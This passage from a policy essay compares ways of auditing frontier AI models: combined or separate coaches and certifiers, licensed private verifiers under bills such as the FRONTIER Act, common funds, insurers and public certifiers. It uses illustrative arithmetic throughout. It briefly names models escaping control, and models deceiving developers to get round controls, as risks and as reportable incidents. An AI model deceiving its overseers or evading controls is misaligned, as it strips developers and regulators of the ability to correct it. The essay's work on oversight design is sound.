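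Stein and colleagues expect the most independent auditors to be less flexible and efficient than private ones, but think independence is worth that loss where failures could badly harm outsiders. The size of the loss depends heavily on how many qualified people there are. The three-year rule for notified bodies' staff is tolerable in an industry with thousands of manufacturers, because an assessor who can't work on one company's devices can work on another's. With only a handful of frontier developers, the same rule could leave an evaluator's most experienced staff with very few models they were allowed to judge.

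## Which arrangement would suit AI?

DeAngelo's formula for the quality of an audit multiplies the auditor's chance of finding a fault by its chance of reporting it. It takes the fault as given, so it leaves out the main thing a coach does, which is to help the developer remove faults before anyone judges the model. Adding the chance that the model is unsafe to begin with makes it possible to compare bodies that coach, certify or do both:

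chance of certifying an unsafe model = p(1 − dr)

Here p is the chance that a model is unsafe when the developer presents it, d is the chance that the certifier finds the fault, and r is the chance that the certifier reports a fault it has found. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, and the certifier finds 40 per cent of the faults and reports 95 per cent of those it finds. It then stops 76 of the unsafe models and certifies the other 124.

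### Four arrangements compared

The inputs below are illustrative guesses.

| Arrangement | p | d | r | Unsafe models certified per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant certifier and no coach | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 124 |
| One body that coaches and certifies | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 61 |
| The same body, blind to faults it missed as coach | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 95 |
| Separate coach, and a certifier with inside access | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 52 |

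An insurer would care more about the share of certified models that are unsafe, but ranking the four arrangements by that share gives the same order. The formula does not count safe models that an overcautious certifier rejects.

Most of the improvement over the strict outside certifier comes from the coaching. A body that coached well and then certified every model would let 120 unsafe ones through, slightly fewer than the outside certifier would. Because the result depends so heavily on how well coaching works, there is good reason to distrust the guess about p. If coaching mostly taught developers to pass the test, p might fall only to 0.18, and the blind coach would certify 142 unsafe models, more than the outside certifier would.

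The two rows for the combined body differ only in d, and 0.70 is probably too high. Of 1,000 models, 200 start out unsafe. Suppose the coach finds the fault in 140 of them and the developer properly repairs 80. That leaves 120 unsafe models, 60 with faults the coach found and 60 with faults it missed. If the combined body catches all the known faults in June and none of the others, d is 0.50 and it certifies 78 unsafe models. So a combined body is more likely to notice that a developer ignored its advice than that its advice was incomplete.

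The research on auditors doesn't support a gap in r as large as the one between 0.95 and 0.70. The combined body would do better than the separate pair if it reported more than about 81 per cent of the faults it found. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest after changes to who chose, paid and checked them, even though they continued to give advice. A government may therefore be able to raise the combined body's reporting above 81 per cent without banning advice.

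### What a shortage of experts does

Splitting the work between two bodies takes more people. If that resulted in a weaker coach (p of 0.16) and a certifier no better than the distant one, the two bodies would certify 99 unsafe models, compared with 61 for one strong body.

Developers might also release models that the separate certifier hadn't had time to examine. If about one model in seven were released unexamined, using separate institutions to coach and certify would no longer have an advantage.

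Lack of access would hurt the separate certifier in a similar way. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, notes that an evaluator's access shapes its whole method. When the coach is good but the strict certifier has no inside access, the certifier lets through 74 unsafe models, more than the combined body does at its best. Anyone who wants to separate the two jobs therefore has to secure inside access for the certifier.

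### Banning advice

The EU already has something close to a full ban on combining the two roles for certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. Article 31 of its AI Act bars the notified bodies that assess these systems from taking part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, and from any other work that might conflict with their independent judgement, in particular consultancy. They must also be independent of the developer's competitors, a point on which the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 checklist is weaker. The article doesn't cover general-purpose models such as Claude, which need no certificate from a notified body.

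For frontier models, the harm from a full ban depends on whether anyone else would do the coaching. If nobody did, p would go back to 0.20, and even a strict certifier with inside access would pass 86 unsafe models. Other coaches exist, including Goodfire and FAR.AI, but a ban would make METR choose between giving recommendations and issuing verdicts, and few organisations could replace it in either role.

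The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is much looser. Developers who sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched and could not find a qualified evaluator. Independence here mainly means freedom from the developer's money and control, so an evaluator that gave free advice could probably still qualify. The exception for a failed search is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it lets a model reach the public without outside evaluation when evaluators are busiest.

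AEF-1 has a similar gap, since its questions about control and employment wouldn't identify an evaluator that suggested a filter without pay and then judged it.

Brundage and colleagues want more than disclosure. They call for a strict boundary between assurance and consulting, standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL. These organisations would all get more work if audits became compulsory, but some would lose business under strict rules on consulting.

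### Narrower bans and divided evaluators

A rule that bans evaluators only from coaching and certifying the same client would let one coach Anthropic and certify OpenAI's models. This works in American defence contracting, where there are thousands of clients. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the evaluator would be judging a direct rival of the company it was coaching, and would hold both companies' secrets. Two evaluators might also end up certifying each other's clients every few months, which would give each a reason to go easy on the other's advice.

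The ban would probably be better if it applied only to safeguards the evaluator had advised on. An evaluator that suggested a filter couldn't judge that filter while the developer used it, but could judge the company's monitoring system. American credit rating agencies follow a similar rule for the securities they advise on. The rule would require a written record of all advice, including suggestions made on weekly calls, to show which safeguards the evaluator couldn't judge.

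The record would also show when a ban on judging one safeguard affected the verdict on the whole model. If the filter is the main reason to think a chatbot won't help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator barred from judging the filter can't sign a statement about biological risk. It could sign the rest of the verdict and leave that statement to another body. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting for audits that need more kinds of expertise than one organisation has.

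Internal separation works better in large firms than in small ones. Accenture could keep its advisers and assessors in different buildings, but METR has only a few dozen people, who would still see each other regularly. A two-year waiting period would be impractical because developers replace their models too quickly.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Under a plan published in Tech Policy Press, developers would pay into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so contributions would grow with the industry. For the largest companies in 2025, that would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what a big American company pays for its financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. It would rotate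 assessors who worked with only one company, and assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

This resembles the central fund in Gujarat, and it would remove the developer's two easiest ways of rewarding leniency. But under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Classification societies also set up their own examiner, but they did so under EU law, and the European Commission checks the result. A voluntary fund would have no such check, and a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying or limit access.

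A fund could easily keep coaches and certifiers apart by checking who advised a developer and assigning someone else to assess its models. A developer choosing its own certifier has little reason to rule out its coach.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would instead have governments license private bodies to judge developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government sets the safety outcomes, developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and the government holds that regulator to account. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom turned it into model legislation. Most of these proposals call the licensed bodies independent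 verification organisations, or IVOs.

Supporters argue that legislators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that any detailed rule they write will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the work and can change their methods without waiting for a new law. In Fathom's announcement welcoming a federal bill along these lines, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" will work. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the same bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law.

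This is a good argument against fixing tests in a statute, because the tests would become outdated and developers would know what to train for. It is weaker as an argument for competition. Classification societies also compete and revise their own rules, yet some still have very poor records in port inspections.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill that Fathom and King welcomed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026. Its verification rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess, at least every six months, how well the developer controls catastrophic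 risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for instance through a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes control.

A model meets the standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about this, so a lenient one would find it easy to justify its decisions.

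The bill would also make the verifier a coach. Suppose the IVO reports that attackers can get round the biological filter and recommends adding a second one. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considers that adequate. Within three weeks, the IVO could approve its own suggestion before the developer had built it.

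The rules on losing a licence also encourage an IVO to give advice. If a model it has verified turns out not to meet the standard, the IVO loses its licence unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs, and that the developer's failure to make them is to blame. An IVO that clearly reported a flaw but left the repair to the engineers might therefore lose its licence. A cautious IVO would protect itself by recommending more than the developer could use.

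The official in charge, an under secretary in the Commerce Department, would write the conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Those rules could ban separate consulting contracts, but they could hardly ban the recommendations that the bill itself requires. However, the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings or check a repair, and that power doesn't require using the same IVO. A different IVO, using its own attacks, would address much of the self-review threat.

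The bill would provide far stronger access than any current agreement. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and a refusal could cost up to $1 million a day. The government could read the full report and review any redaction that it or a participating state's attorney general considered too broad. METR has none of these rights at Anthropic.

The bill would remove one incentive for IVOs to be careful. Victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Under that rule, RINA would probably have paid nothing for the Erika. The immunity might attract verifiers to a market where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it would leave their licence as the main thing they could lose.

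An adverse opinion also wouldn't stop a release by itself. The bill's verification section fines developers for refusing access or missing a report, but not for failing the assessment. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Below that threshold, the developer could publish the adverse report and release the model anyway. The p(1 − dr) formula assumes that reporting a fault stops the model, so under this bill it would underestimate how many unsafe models get through in every arrangement. If a report led to action only half the time, the separate coach and certifier would let through 86 unsafe models instead of 52.

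### Connecticut and California

Connecticut's version is voluntary. The governor signed it into law on June 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a pilot running from October 2027 until March 2031, with up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, its own measurements and its own conflict-of-interest policy, and the state decides whether to approve the proposal. Trying five different definitions would be a useful experiment, but developers could look for the one that is easiest to meet.

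The developer gets a modest benefit in return. If someone sues it over an injury or property damage, it can show the court that its model passed, but only for the kind of harm that the IVO checked. It loses that right if it was reckless, misled the IVO or failed to make a repair the IVO required. It also can't use the evidence to defend itself against enforcement by the state. So Connecticut's IVOs will both prescribe repairs and vouch for the result, but a court doesn't have to believe them. The state can also withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the harm that the IVO was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were at fault.

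California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, first offered developers much more. It would have given civil immunity to the maker of any AI model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A lenient certifier could then have failed to protect victims and also deprived them of compensation. By May 2025, the bill instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

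The bill kept changing. In June 2026 it was about a state commission on AI standards and safety (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026), but by the end it was about IVOs. It passed on August 30, 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), although AI Frontiers counted it as a failure. The governor approved it on September 9 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Virginia has been more cautious. It gave a legislative commission until November 2026 to study IVOs and whether the state could license them (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*).

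### Who hires the verifier

AI Frontiers' main objection is that, under these laws and proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to show its independence from the AI industry, yet a verifier of the largest developers might get most of its income from two or three of them. The bill itself forbids making payment depend on the result in its separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies, but for IVOs it leaves such matters to regulation.

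Fathom proposes holding verifiers accountable for outcomes, which would work well if bad outcomes were common. Suppose a lenient verifier has five clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would not pass 50 per cent for about 14 years. By then the verifier would have taken business from stricter rivals, and its staff would sincerely point to a clean record. Shipping, by contrast, had thousands of inspections a year to reveal which certifiers were bad.

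Smaller failures would help to fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, including model thefts and cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If one IVO's clients had many more of these incidents than another's, the government could investigate. It would have to compare them carefully, since a developer with good monitoring will find more incidents to report.

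Assigning IVOs to developers centrally would fix most of the problem while keeping private verifiers, whose methods can change. It would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Fathom want, but verifiers could still compete for the government's approval by finding more faults. The main loss would be that a developer couldn't leave an incompetent verifier. Letting the developer appeal to the licensing body seems a better remedy than letting it choose its own verifier.

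### Insurers who bear the loss

AI Frontiers would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a weak filter has to pay if the filter fails, so it has reason to inspect carefully. It also has good reason to give advice, because every fault the developer fixes makes a claim less likely. Combining the two roles looks much less corrupt when the adviser loses money by being wrong. Germany's first TÜV inspection body began this way. Tech Policy Press recalls that after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected steam boilers and insured them.

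Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to price the risk, and an explosion rarely ruined the insurer. Suppose, by contrast, that an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A $5 million inspection that halved that year's risk would spare everyone else nearly $50 million in expected losses. But it would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it unless the law required it to.

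These figures are invented too, and a higher compulsory limit would help. But insurers seem reluctant to cover such risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Tech Policy Press says the possible harm is hard to insure because it could be global. Both also see a role for insurers. By charging less to cover developers with a credible assessment, insurers could give developers a commercial reason to get one, as marine insurers do for shipowners when they insist that a ship stay in class.

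Competition could weaken insurers as well. The OECD found that marine insurers covered substandard ships when business was poor. An insurer would badly want to know about a hole in a filter it had recommended, but it could still fail to notice one, so insurance would improve r more than d. Insurance seems most useful for common and moderate losses, such as when an AI agent deletes a customer's records, and least useful for the catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act covers.

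### A public certifier with private coaches

A government could instead certify frontier models itself and leave coaching to private firms. Developers could not shop around for a certifier, and the certifier would have no fees to protect. With a legal right of entry, it would not have to worry about being invited back. The EU's AI Act does this on a small scale. Developers of high-risk systems can normally choose their notified body, but a public authority takes that role for certain biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

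Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI shows that a public body can find serious flaws in frontier safeguards, so the objection to a government certifier is more about scale than ability. It would need enough people to examine every important model on a deadline, and developers can pay those people much more than a government can. A government that wants its own companies to win a race with another country may also be reluctant to refuse them a certificate.

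If the British institute became the certifier, it too would have to change, either by handing its weekly meetings with developers to someone else or by having another team write the verdict.

A smaller public role would be easier to staff. Licensed private bodies could do most of the work. The government could assign one to each developer, pay it from a levy and repeat some of its tests without warning. This would use the parts of the Gujarat reform that also suit AI and keep enough skill inside the government to notice bad work. The US Coast Guard had partly lost that skill by the time El Faro sank.

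### While there are too few experts

None of the formal schemes is ready for the next few models. The FRONTIER Act would give developers up to a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one able to take a client. Meanwhile, METR and a few others will keep advising developers and giving opinions on their models, because there is hardly anyone else to do it.

A second team could make that arrangement much safer, even if it knew less than METR. In the earlier example, the combined body certifies 61 unsafe models in every 1,000. If a small outside team then tested the models that body had passed, found only 30 per cent of the remaining faults and reported 95 per cent of those, the number would fall to 44, which is lower than with a separate coach and certifier. If the combined body is blind to its own mistakes, it certifies 95 unsafe models, and the second team would reduce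 that to 68. Both results assume that the second team is no worse at finding the faults the first body missed than at finding others, so it should have different habits and shouldn't see the first body's list of attacks until it has tried its own.

In June, that might mean giving four people who had never spoken to the engineers two weeks and full access to the system to try to break the filter. Afterwards, the evaluator that had suggested the filter in March could explain how it worked. The regulator would get both reports and a list of all the evaluator's advice. If the reports disagreed, the regulator would at least know which part of the safeguard to examine before deciding.
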